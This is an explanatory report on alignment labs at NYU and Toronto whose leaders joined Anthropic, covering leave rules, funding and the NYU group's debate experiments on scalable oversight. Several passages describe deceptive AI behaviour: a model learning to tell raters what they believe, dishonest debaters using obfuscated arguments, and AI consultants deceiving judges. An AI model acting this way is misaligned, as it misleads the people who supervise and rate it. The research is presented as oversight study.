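# University machine learning labs that turned to AI alignment and whose leaders joined frontier companies

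## How a university lab works and what its leader's departure can remove

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when people cannot easily check the systems' work. In the early 2020s, several professors of machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data, turned their university labs to this research. They also took posts at frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Sam Bowman, a specialist in language models, started an alignment group at New York University (NYU) and is now on long-term leave to work at Anthropic. Roger Grosse, who studies how neural networks learn, is both an associate professor at the University of Toronto and a member of Anthropic's alignment team. David Duvenaud, whose earlier work was on probabilistic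 models, led a team at Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, then returned to his professorship at Toronto.

Many other academics have made similar moves. The Atlantic's rough count found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. It is easy to find out that a professor has joined a company, but harder to find out what research and which trained people remained at the university, partly because a university lab is a looser group than the word "lab" suggests.

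### What alignment researchers study

In the post that announced his group on an NYU site, Bowman described the technical task as aligning powerful AI systems "with the values and goals of their operators". He gave an example of why this is difficult. Developers often adjust a language model by having people rate its answers and training it towards those that score well. If they reward truthfulness, a model with little grasp of its own situation will probably learn something close to telling the truth, but one that understands who its developers are might learn to tell them whatever they already believe. The developers would rate both models highly, and much alignment research is an attempt to tell the two apart.

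Most of the work in these labs is experimental. Bowman planned "sandwiching" studies, in which people must solve a task reliably using an AI tool that knows things they do not but also makes mistakes. Grosse wants to find out which training examples are responsible when a system does something surprising. Such experiments are most informative on large models, and universities build few of those. Academic labs working alone produced about 65% of large-scale machine learning models in the early 2010s and less than 10% in the 2020s, according to 爱范儿. Bowman complained in his post that academics still based their arguments mainly on older systems, or on ones small enough to run on a university's computing cluster.

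### The principal investigator

A lab's principal investigator is the professor who leads it, raises its money and supervises its students. Under the University of Toronto's *Graduate Supervision Guidelines* (2017), a supervisor meets each student regularly, comments on thesis drafts and helps the student choose a topic that fits the time limit of the degree. The supervisor also helps set up a committee of at least three members, which meets with a doctoral student at least once a year. In some research groups, students have to fit their projects into work already under way, so the professor largely determines their subject. Supervisors also introduce students to other researchers, advise them on careers and, in practice, give references, which depend on personal knowledge of the student. On NYU's *Advising and Admissions* page, Bowman says he can refer people to Anthropic only if he has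 worked with them directly for several months.

Students first need a professor to admit them. On the University of Toronto page *How to join my research group*, Duvenaud tells applicants that he usually takes about one graduate student a year and that their chances are probably not good. One reason he gives is the shortage of machine learning professors, "since so many have gone to industry". At that rate, if one professor sits out an admissions round, one place is lost, which matters because there are so few.

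A lab's funding also depends on its professor. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency whose grants Bowman has held, makes its awards to universities. But it chooses what to fund largely on the basis of the named investigator's knowledge and ability, and it expects that person to remain closely involved, according to NSF's *Award Administration* (2024). In machine learning, the investigator must also find computing power, either by spending grant money on it or by getting time on someone else's machines.

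None of these tasks belongs to the lab as an organisation. Bowman wrote in his founding post that university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments". He was being modest about a new group of about a dozen researchers, but the remark helps in working out what a departure removed, because a label is easy to keep. The NYU Alignment Research Group's website remains online and directs visitors to individual researchers' pages for publications and funding, while Bowman now describes himself as having led the group "during 2022-24". The name alone doesn't show whether the group still admits or trains anyone.

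A lab's research can also continue after its name disappears. The NYU group overlapped with older groups in the same departments, and a student with another adviser there could continue the same research under a different name. Sometimes members of a lab leave with its leader. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, moved from Toronto to Google in 2013, two of his graduate students went with him, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and money is all you need*.

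### Leave, dual appointments, temporary stays and resignation

A professor on leave works elsewhere but keeps the university post. Admissions tend to stop first. During his leave, Bowman kept advising research at NYU but accepted no new students, and for the academic years 2023–24 and 2024–25 he also recruited no visitors or staff. Professors can keep supervising existing students from a distance. The University of Toronto expects a supervisor on research leave to keep reading drafts, and advises finding an acting supervisor if that fails. McGill University's *Graduate Student Supervision* (2026) requires the department to add a co-supervisor whenever the main supervisor goes on leave. NSF requires a plan for overseeing a grant project if the investigator will be away for more than three months, and may end the award if the plan is unsatisfactory.

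These arrangements suit an absence of a semester or a year. Tulane University's *Leaves of Absence* ordinarily limits leave for a job elsewhere to one year, and Michigan State University's *Faculty Handbook* (1993) says leaves "usually do not extend beyond one year". At NYU's Steinhardt school, the dean may grant one or more semesters without pay. Bowman's leave began in 2022. Unlike a resignation, a leave this long may prevent the department from appointing a permanent successor, because the professor still holds the post.

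A professor with a dual appointment holds a university post and a company job at the same time. Before ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), many of the top corporate labs let established academics keep their university posts at least part-time and continue training students. The university lab can keep running under this arrangement, but the professor has less time for it. On the University of Toronto's *Graduate Students* page, Grosse invites applications from new graduate students but not from postdocs (researchers who have recently finished a PhD). Outside funding can continue too. The funder Schmidt Sciences lists him in its *Fellows Community* directory as a 2024 senior fellow, with both of his jobs. For its own grants, NSF sets a threshold at a 25% cut in the time an investigator promised to a project. If it judges that the cut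 would seriously harm the work, it can ask for a replacement, renegotiate the award or begin to terminate it. Smaller losses of attention are much harder to detect, because public records don't show whether a student sees a supervisor once a week or once a month.

A temporary stay differs from a long leave only in that the professor comes back, which is often uncertain at the start. Duvenaud returned from Anthropic after what he calls an extended sabbatical. When a professor returns, the interruption to admissions and supervision is limited, and the professor may bring back experience that no university could have provided. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers this movement out and back ideal. But he expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese news report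 based on an article in The Information.

When a professor resigns, the university has to reassign their duties. At McGill University, the department must arrange a new supervisor who has the time and, where necessary, the money to support the student, ideally without changing the basic thesis research. If a supervisor instead stays at the university but declines to continue with a student, the student has two months to find a replacement before the university issues a notice of withdrawal from the programme. With an NSF grant, the university can nominate a substitute investigator, close the project, or agree to transfer the unspent money to the professor's new employer, provided that the employer takes over responsibility for the work. A frontier company seems to have little reason to accept a university-sized grant on those terms, so a substitute or a closure is more likely. Bowman, Grosse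 and Duvenaud have all kept their university posts.

### Papers and people

Papers are a lab's most visible product, and some that appear after a professor's move report work that began before it. Duvenaud and two co-authors put *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* online within about a month of his start at Anthropic in June 2023, so they must have done most of the research earlier. Because writing, peer review and publication take time, such papers can keep appearing for a year or more, which makes a lab look healthier than it is.

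Papers by the students and colleagues who stayed, with or without the professor's name on them, are better evidence that alignment research continued at the university. Company papers with university co-authors are harder to classify. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), a study of attacks that fill a model's prompt with hundreds of examples of bad behaviour, has Bowman, Grosse and Duvenaud among its authors. Its first author, Cem Anil, completed a PhD at the University of Toronto under Grosse and Hinton and is now a research scientist at Anthropic. Toronto's training, Anthropic's resources or both could be given credit for the paper, but it would be a mistake to count it as work the universities produced on their own.

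Some trainees (PhD students, postdocs, research scientists and junior researchers in a lab) finish their training, as Anil did. Others leave early, perhaps because their supervisor has gone or because a company has offered them a job before they complete their degree. The university then loses someone it had invested in and who might have become a teacher there, but alignment research need not suffer if they continue it at the company.

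The students a lab never admitted after its leader left are the hardest to count because they cannot be identified. Duvenaud spent about sixteen months at Anthropic. At a rate of one student a year, his lab would have lost roughly one or two places if he admitted nobody in that time. The loss to the field would be smaller, since a good applicant may find another supervisor. Bowman, for example, encouraged applicants to approach his colleagues in the NYU group.

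### Why a fall in papers proves little

Simple counts of Duvenaud's papers can suggest that his output fell or rose after he joined Anthropic in mid-2023, depending on which years are compared. His curriculum vitae lists 11 refereed publications for 2019, 7 for 2020, 5 for 2021, 2 for 2022, 2 for 2023 and 4 for 2024. The average fell by about half, from just over six a year in 2019 to 2022 to three a year in 2023 and 2024, but the 2024 count was double that of 2022.

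Neither comparison measures the effect of the move. The decline happened before he left, and two of the four papers from 2024 came out of work with Anthropic's researchers. Nobody can observe what would have happened had the professor stayed. Students graduate, collaborations end and experiments on large models grow more expensive regardless of who employs the professor.

Professors also change their minds about what to study. In a note dated November 2023 on his page for applicants, Duvenaud warned that he did not plan to spend much time in the near future on probabilistic models or his other earlier subjects, because he had turned to questions about governing very capable AI. Grosse had announced a similar change while still an assistant professor, writing in *Roger Grosse*, a profile on the website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, that he intended to focus on safety as much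 as he could. A change like this can slow a lab's output for a while and close its older lines of research even if the professor stays at the university. It can also be the professor's reason for joining a company, and in that case it would be wrong to blame the move for the fall in papers, since the change of direction caused both.

Bowman was already on sabbatical at Anthropic when he announced the NYU group, so he was away for the whole time he led it, and there is hardly an earlier period to compare. The group's papers show what it managed to do with a leader who worked mainly elsewhere, but not how much more it would have done with him on campus.

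Several kinds of evidence can narrow the uncertainty. Appointment and funding records show who held which post and whether grants kept arriving, but not how much time a professor gave to students. Publication lists can show whether the people who stayed kept working on alignment, if one checks dates and affiliations instead of just counting papers. Trainees' later jobs show where the benefit of their training went, but leave out people the lab might have admitted but didn't. Other labs whose leaders made different arrangements give a rough indication of what might have happened otherwise. However, there are few of them, and their leaders chose those arrangements for reasons that may also have affected the research.

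Statistical studies of departing scientists come closest to separating cause from coincidence, because they cover many cases. Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* describes one prompted by concern that professors who left for companies would pass on less knowledge to students. Some researchers use natural experiments, such as sudden deaths, in which the scientist did not choose to leave. But a death differs from a leave of absence, and results from other sciences may not carry over to alignment. Testimony from the professors and their critics is the best source on why people moved and on unrecorded, informal supervision. It is weaker evidence of what the universities lost, because the professors have a decision to defend and did not see what would have happened had they stayed.

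## Appointment and funding records at New York University and Toronto

By the end of 2023, Bowman, Grosse and Duvenaud were working with Anthropic while keeping their professorships. Bowman went on leave in the summer of 2022, Grosse was a visiting researcher at the company, and Duvenaud worked there from June 2023 to October 2024. Most of these dates come from the professors' pages and from announcements by their universities and funders, some of which are out of date or contradict each other.

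### Bowman's turn to alignment and his leave

In 2021 Bowman circulated a position paper about hype in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He thought researchers trying to restrain exaggerated claims about language models often overcorrected, for example by citing the failures of old systems after newer ones had improved on them. He argued that this could make the field less credible when it warned about present-day harms and less prepared for much larger effects later. He also wanted to introduce his colleagues to arguments about AI risk, because conversations at conferences had given him the impression that most active researchers did not know them.

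Bowman's new research funding at about that time was for more conventional work. In 2021 he won a Google research award and an NSF CAREER award, a grant for early-career professors, according to the NYU Center for Data Science's staff profile, *Sam Bowman*. On his NYU page, Bowman describes both awards, along with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on risks from advanced AI, as funding for data collection and crowdsourcing. In April 2022 he received one of the grants in a much larger round specifically for alignment, which Open Philanthropy announced in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*.

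In May 2022 Bowman advertised for researchers to help set up a centre at NYU. He wanted it to resemble the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, but to focus on experiments with large language models. Open Philanthropy was funding the first project, on debate, a method in which two AI systems or people argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge. Bowman was willing to match industry pay for the right person, and for the most junior role he would accept a few thoughtful forum posts as a qualification. He warned applicants that he would be visiting Anthropic in the coming year and would be a less hands-on mentor than in later years, so he wanted his first hires to be fairly independent.

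Bowman therefore planned the group and the visit together, and he seems to have expected the visit to last about a year. He had also just won tenure, or was about to. His NYU page lists his promotion to associate professor directly below the news of the group. Tenure makes a long absence less risky, since the university can't easily take the post away.

Bowman announced the NYU Alignment Research Group later in 2022, during his sabbatical at Anthropic. Its first members included research scientists and PhD students, and it had a second principal investigator and an outside adviser. In the announcement, on an NYU site, he said he expected the group to hire another couple of PhD students in the next admissions round and planned at least one open call for junior researchers, engineers and postdocs in the following year. For readers who wanted a job in alignment straight away, he recommended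 five other places: Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind, the non-profit Redwood Research and Jacob Steinhardt's lab at Berkeley, the only one of the five at a university. He acknowledged that some of the other four might also be doing some of the most dangerous work in the field.

Bowman's plans to expand lasted only until the recruiting halt of 2023–24, and the expected end of his leave kept changing. On his NYU page, he wrote that it would run "through at least 2025", but in the heading he put a question mark in place of the end date. The NYU Center for Data Science still lists him as on leave "through at least Spring 2025", about a year and a half after that date. On his personal page, Bowman calls it a "long-term leave" and gives no end date. In *Samuel Bowman*, a biography on the website of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, he refers to the time "when I was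 active at NYU".

He has now been away for more than four years. It is unclear whether NYU repeatedly renewed a fixed-term leave or agreed to an open-ended one.

### Who leads the NYU group now

Bowman says he led the group from 2022 to 2024. But NYU (2026), in a notice dated 30 July 2026, named him as one of its three current leaders, with He He and Mengye Ren, who are both assistant professors of computer science and data science. Microsoft had just admitted the group to its External Red Team Alliance, a programme for university researchers and other outside experts in AI safety and security, and had given it $25,000 to spend as it liked.

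Old text may explain part of the conflict. In the notice, NYU gave Bowman's professorial title but did not mention his leave or his job at Anthropic. It described the group's research as addressing "longer-term concerns about the impacts of deploying highly-capable AI systems", words that also appear on the NYU Alignment Research Group's home page. NYU probably copied them from there, and may have taken Bowman's role from an equally old page, such as his own NYU page, which still lists him as the group's "Co-PI", or joint principal investigator. Ren's name is harder to explain because Bowman launched the group with only one collaborating principal investigator, so at least some of the information in the notice must be more recent.

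Most likely, He He and Ren run the group from day to day and Bowman is a leader mostly in name. Bowman is better placed than a university news writer to know when he stopped. The NYU Center for Data Science's *Jacob Pfau*, an entry for a doctoral student, adds a little evidence. Pfau's biography there, which dates from about 2022, lists Bowman and He He as joint supervisors, but the faculty adviser field contains only He He's name. That could reflect how NYU registers advisers. Still, the group had two professors on campus in the summer of 2026 and was attracting outside money, so it had outlasted Bowman's daily involvement.

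The centre that he advertised in May 2022 seems never to have been established. A research centre usually has its own staff and budget, which help it survive a founder's departure. The NYU Alignment Research Group describes itself on its home page as "a set of researchers", and NYU's 2026 notice also refers only to a group.

A shortage of applicants was apparently not the reason. When somebody online proposed a New York hub to find talent and handle logistics for the planned group, Bowman replied that his lab was, for the time being, "bottlenecked on things other than talent and outside support", but didn't name them. His own time is a likely one, given what he had told job applicants about the coming year, though this is a guess.

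### An Anthropic researcher becomes an NYU professor

While Bowman was on leave, NYU hired Pavel Izmailov, who had earned his PhD there and then worked at OpenAI. He was on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In one experiment, the team used the older model GPT-2 to supervise the much stronger GPT-4, as a stand-in for humans supervising a system they can't fully evaluate. According to NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, the results were mixed but promising.

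In the spring of 2025, Izmailov was a researcher at Anthropic. Izmailov (2025) announced in *Keynote 6*, a speaker's biography for a conference workshop, that he would become an assistant professor at NYU that autumn. He kept his Anthropic job. His website lists both posts and a machine learning course he taught at NYU in autumn 2025 and spring 2026. His former adviser's group page, maintained by Wilson, also lists both jobs.

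NYU is less explicit about the arrangement. When NYU Tandon welcomed Izmailov, it described him as someone "who has worked at" OpenAI and Anthropic, which readers could easily take to mean that both jobs were over. The school's directory entry, *Pavel Izmailov*, lists his degrees and research interests but no company post. Anyone relying only on official university pages would miss the dual appointment, which Izmailov states openly.

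Izmailov belongs to the engineering school's computer science department, and alignment is one of his several interests, along with reasoning and AI for science. NYU did not name him among the leaders of the alignment group, so it is hard to call him a replacement for Bowman. But he is a member of CILVR, a machine learning group that overlaps with the alignment group, and he was teaching on campus in his first year. Counting only departures would also be misleading, since NYU gained a professor with experience at two frontier companies while another professor was largely unavailable.

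### Grosse's two posts

Grosse turned towards safety at Toronto before he went to Anthropic. In his statement for the Future of Life Institute, he said he would focus on safety as much as he could without compromising the quality of his research. His group was already training neural networks to give answers that are easy to check, using a game in which one network tries to convince another with a proof. The group also planned to study when a network might develop an internal process that pursues its own objective. In April 2022, Grosse received funding in the same Open Philanthropy round as Bowman.

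By 2023 Grosse was a visiting researcher at Anthropic. In a talk that December, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (Grosse, 2023), he described a project he had carried out there with two of his students, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, who were also working at the company. An influence function is a formula that estimates how a model would change if one training example had more or less weight. Earlier reported uses of the method had involved models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Grosse's team applied it to Anthropic models with up to about 50 billion.

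Much of the method came from Bae's doctoral research at the university, while the company supplied the models. Bae and Anil did not lose their supervisor when he went to California, because they were working with him there. A student who stayed in Toronto may have had a different experience.

Some time after that talk, Grosse went from visiting the company to working there. His title is now "Member of Technical Staff", and he works on training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. Goldberg (2026), writing for the university's Faculty of Arts and Science, reports that he "divides his time between Toronto and Silicon Valley". Neither source specifies how much time he spends on each role.

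He kept his Canadian appointments throughout. Since 2017 he has held an AI chair from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which runs the chair programme with federal money. CIFAR renewed his chair in 2023 and now lists Anthropic among his institutions, along with the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. In July 2024 he took up a second chair, at the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society.

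His two jobs overlap in subject. For the fellowship he won in 2024, Schmidt Sciences describes two problems that developers need to solve before they can demonstrate that a system is safe. They need to determine which properties of a model have changed after a stage of training, and to find very rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or put an upper limit on their probability. Schmidt Sciences lists his affiliation for the project as Toronto, but the first problem is close to what he studies at Anthropic, and he could easily use an idea from one job in the other. The overlap probably helps him get more done in the same time, though it also makes his work harder to credit to one employer.

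### Duvenaud's stay at Anthropic and return

Duvenaud had worked with companies for years before he joined Anthropic. According to his curriculum vitae, he held a fellowship at the Montreal company Element AI from 2016 to 2019 and a visiting post at Google's Toronto AI lab from 2020 to 2022. He also advised Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, and the investment firm Radical Ventures. Both advisory roles ended in June 2023, the month he started at Anthropic. He held his Toronto professorship throughout, so the main change in 2023 was that company work took him further away from it.

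He was also concerned with alignment before the move. He helped organise workshops at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, on reliable machine learning in 2016 and aligned AI in 2017. In the spring of 2023 he gave interviews to the CBC and the BBC about the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. But his published research before then was mostly on other subjects, and it is hard to give a single date for his change of direction.

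At Anthropic he led a team of five that designed and built evaluations, which test what a model can and will do. The team's task was to fulfil the commitments on evaluation integrity in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models become more capable. His management duties and obligations to the company would have been difficult to combine with running a lab in another country.

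Toronto gave Duvenaud a new chair before he left Anthropic. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Lie appointed Director of SRI* (2024) announced that he and Grosse, both then working with Anthropic, would each hold a Schwartz Reisman Chair for five years from 1 July 2024. Their predecessor, Gillian Hadfield, had held the only such chair before the institute added a second. Duvenaud's stay at Anthropic ended about three months after his term began. The offer may have helped bring him back, or he may have already decided to return when he accepted it.

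His work changed somewhat after he returned. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, says in its profile *David Duvenaud* that he now works mainly on how to keep states and institutions aligned with human interests once AI can do most of what people do. He has organised a series of workshops on that theme. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are*, he has also served on an advisory group on safe and secure AI for the Canadian government.

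Duvenaud's outside commitments also continued. Since 2024 he has co-directed a charity, the AI Safety Foundation. In 2025 he became a scientific adviser to Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and to LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer kinds of AI. He took on the same role at AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, in January 2026. He also advised a start-up, Workshop Labs, from June 2025 to March 2026, and until April 2026 he was involved in a drug design company he had co-founded in 2022. These roles may take only a few hours a month each, and several of them concern alignment, but they show that a professor who returns to campus may still divide his attention.

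### Rules on leave and outside work

The universities must have agreed to these arrangements, but they have published few of the terms. A one-year limit like those at Tulane and Michigan State would have ended Bowman's leave in 2023 unless someone had made an exception. The rule at NYU's Steinhardt school does not apply to him, because his posts are in linguistics, data science and computer science. The NYU Center for Data Science gives only the outdated end date and does not say who approved the leave or whether it has conditions.

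Toronto was more open about its professors' second jobs. In *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute*, the university said that both new chairholders were working at Anthropic and presented this as part of their expertise. It expected them to help set the institute's research agenda and share its findings with policymakers. It did not state how much time they had to give the university, or whether their work for Anthropic counted towards it.

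Funders' rules can be stricter. Canada Research Chairs, the Canadian government's main scheme for research professorships, requires holders to be full-time employees of the university and obliges the university to report anyone who leaves or can't perform the duties. Duvenaud's chair probably expired in 2022, before he went to Anthropic, although he still gives the title in his curriculum vitae. He won it in 2017 at the junior level, where a term lasts five years, and he lists no renewal. The Schwartz Reisman Institute calls him a past recipient. Grosse also held a Canada Research Chair, but he does not list it among his current positions. The CIFAR chairs, by contrast, evidently allowed a company job, since CIFAR renewed Grosse's the same year he was visiting Anthropic.

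Bowman's relevant funder is the NSF, which gave him a CAREER award in 2021. These awards normally last five years, so most of his would have fallen during his leave. Under the NSF's rule on absent investigators, NYU should have had to submit a plan for overseeing the project or propose a substitute investigator. Such a plan would contain more information about supervision than anything on a staff page, but universities do not normally publish these plans.

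Without such documents, readers can only guess how much supervision each professor gave. Bowman does not indicate how often he advised people at NYU. Grosse may have seen more of Bae and Anil at Anthropic than he would have on campus, and Toronto would have had no particular reason to record it. Duvenaud gives the months of his stay but does not say whether he met his Toronto students during it. Students' annual committee reports might settle some of these questions, but they are private.

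### Chairs, fellowships and grants

Funding is easier to trace than working time, although several funders announce only a total. Open Philanthropy's April 2022 round totaled $14,459,002 for 24 named recipients, including Bowman, Grosse and He He. The average was about $600,000 per recipient, but there is no reason to think the grants were equal. Bowman's grant was for "techniques for enhancing human feedback" and He He's was for "truthful and honest AI".

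Open Philanthropy gave $40,000 over three years to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports university researchers, for a project led by Bowman to develop a dataset and methods for aligning language models. Because the money did not go through NYU, it would not appear in a search of the university's own grants. Open Philanthropy adjusted the amount in April 2024, when Bowman had been on leave for almost two years.

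The largest grant to NYU with a published figure is for a project that He He leads with Alex Leader and Dan Zhao, in partnership with an outside organisation called New Foundry. In July 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,077,350 for the project, which tests how well AI agents built on language models can carry out cyber operations, according to Good Ventures' *New York University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*. Microsoft's later gift was about 1% of that amount. The project concerns dangerous capabilities and may have little to do with the alignment group, but the grant shows that He He, one of the professors who stayed, could attract substantial funding for AI safety without Bowman.

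At Toronto the most valuable awards are chairs held by individual professors. Duvenaud values his Schwartz Reisman Chair at 500,000 Canadian dollars, or C$100,000 a year if the institute spreads it evenly over the five-year term. His first CIFAR chair, in 2021, was worth C$750,000. The University of Toronto's *Four U of T computer science researchers named CIFAR AI Chairs* (2021) says these chairs come with five years of dedicated research funding, so his covered all of his time at Anthropic.

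CIFAR renewed his chair for the same amount in May 2026. He was one of 42 researchers to receive a new or renewed chair (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*), and his award was larger than the average of about C$570,000. The programme is partly meant to pay for training graduate students and postdocs, so it bears directly on whether a lab survives.

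The size of Grosse's AI2050 fellowship, from a programme that funds research on making AI beneficial by 2050, is less clear. Schmidt Sciences (2024) promised up to $12 million over two years to 25 fellows, including five senior fellows like Grosse, but gave no individual amounts. Another senior fellow in the group, the computer scientist Carla Gomes, was to receive $1 million, according to Cornell University's *Carla Gomes named Schmidt AI2050 Senior Fellow* (2024). If all five senior fellows received that much, up to $7 million would remain for the 20 early-career fellows, or at most $350,000 each. That split is plausible, so Grosse's award may well have been about $1 million.

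| Recipient | Funder or award | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, Grosse, He He and at least 21 others | Open Philanthropy, alignment round | 2022 | US$14,459,002 in total |
| Bowman's dataset project | Open Philanthropy, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | Amount updated 2024 | US$40,000 over three years |
| He He and two co-leaders | Open Philanthropy, cyber benchmark (Good Ventures) | 2024 | US$2,077,350 |
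| NYU Alignment Research Group | Microsoft gift (NYU) | 2026 | US$25,000 |
| Grosse | CIFAR AI Chair (CIFAR) | 2017, renewed 2023 | Not announced |
| Grosse | Schwartz Reisman Chair (Schwartz Reisman Institute) | 2024 | Not announced |
| Grosse | AI2050 senior fellowship (Schmidt Sciences) | 2024 | Share of up to US$12 million among 25 fellows |
| Duvenaud | CIFAR AI Chair (Duvenaud) | 2021 | C$750,000 |
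| Duvenaud | Schwartz Reisman Chair (Duvenaud) | 2024 | C$500,000 |
| Duvenaud | CIFAR AI Chair, renewal (Duvenaud) | 2026 | C$750,000 |

Neither Toronto professor seems to have lost the support of Canadian funders by working at Anthropic. Duvenaud lists about C$2.05 million in grants and awards from 2017 to 2022, none for 2023, and C$1.25 million from 2024 to 2026. The move may have caused the 2023 gap, but his awards are so large and infrequent that one empty year is weak evidence of this. The earlier funding includes gifts from Google, Samsung and the chipmaker NVIDIA, while the later funding comes almost entirely from the two chairs.

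These chairs support whatever the professor chooses to study, so they do not guarantee a set amount of alignment research or number of students. They would also be of limited use to a lab whose leader resigned, because the institute and CIFAR awarded them to individuals. NYU's alignment researchers have no comparable long-term endowment in Bowman's name, and the largest published grant since he left went to a project that a colleague on campus co-leads.

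## Published research of the New York University group

In his founding post on NYU's site, Bowman proposed sandwiching studies, as well as tests of debate and related methods of supervising AI. He considered these methods promising, but few people had tried them in experiments. He also wanted to know how far a model's written reasoning can diverge from its behaviour. By September 2024 members of the group had published at least nine papers on alignment, eight of them after Bowman went on leave. They worked on debate longer than on any other topic, but since 2025 researchers elsewhere have done most of the new work on it.

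### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that human supervisors cannot judge unaided. Developers need them because training on people's ratings works only as far as raters can tell good answers from bad.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors proposed training AI systems through debate as one remedy. Each debater is rewarded for convincing the judge, so it has an incentive to expose flaws that the judge would have missed. This works only if it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. One known difficulty is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with a practical amount of computing. A dishonest debater could use such arguments to force a draw.

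Researchers testing debate need questions with known answers and debaters who know more than the judge. A team at NYU that included Bowman and He He had already built a suitable question set, QuALITY, to test reading comprehension. It has multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. People who have read a story can usually answer the questions, while people who haven't must rely on what others tell them. The group used QuALITY in all four of its debate studies.

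### Judges who could consult the story

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published the earliest study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, in April 2022, shortly before Bowman's leave. They paid 14 professional writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and included one to three quotations from the story. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers.

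All the judges could look at the whole story during that time. Judges who had only the story were right 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Those who also had the quotations were right 72.3% to 74.0% of the time. Judges who had both the quotations and the arguments scored slightly lower, between 67.7% and 71.7%. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them partway through.

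The arguments may not have helped because neither one in a pair responded to the other, so in October 2022 the team tried adding counter-arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, who had five minutes for each judgment and could again consult the story. They chose correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the opening arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The difference between judging with and without arguments was not statistically significant. The researchers also tried penalising wrong answers more heavily, so that judges would abstain when unsure, but the arguments still made no difference.

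In an online comment, Bowman said the group was "still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task", at least with such tight limits on time and discussion. He said they were quickly looking through other settings.

### Judges who could not see the story

The group next studied debates in which the judge could not read the full story. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at NYU, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, to act as debaters and judges. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge could trust that they came from the story. Judges could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

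At the end, a judge gave a probability for each answer and received a score of log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who never asked for another round scored 0 if certain and right, or −1 after giving each answer 50%. Confident mistakes were penalized heavily, and giving the correct answer only a 10% chance lowered the score by about 3.3 points. Judges therefore had a reason to report their real degree of belief and to stop once further rounds were unlikely to help.

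The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right only half the time. They intended consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human ratings, where a model might learn to defend a falsehood with nobody to contradict it. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies (*p* = 0.04). The team estimated that errors and ambiguities in the questions capped accuracy at about 92.5%. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4 for consultancies.

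Debate had no such advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at deceiving judges at the time. They were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time.

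The 10-point gain in human debates is encouraging but somewhat uncertain. The team added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after it began collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time. The debates and consultancies could therefore differ in ways unrelated to the method, although the researchers partly checked for this.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained a model to debate, which the original proposal requires. They had a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, debate copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches. The researchers played the debate out from both, recorded how confident the judge was at the end, and trained the model to favour the speech that had persuaded the judge more. They could do this without knowing which answer was right. The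 judge was a version of GPT-4 that they had tuned on earlier human judgments, many of them from the NYU debates. It could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

On 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned from example transcripts. Across all stages of training, it was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with a single consultant. Averaging its verdicts on two consultants, one for each answer, raised the 68% to 72%. Showing the judge both consultants' speeches together, without letting them reply to each other, raised its accuracy to 75%. Training the consultants made them more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

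| Study | Judges | Access to the story | Comparison | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
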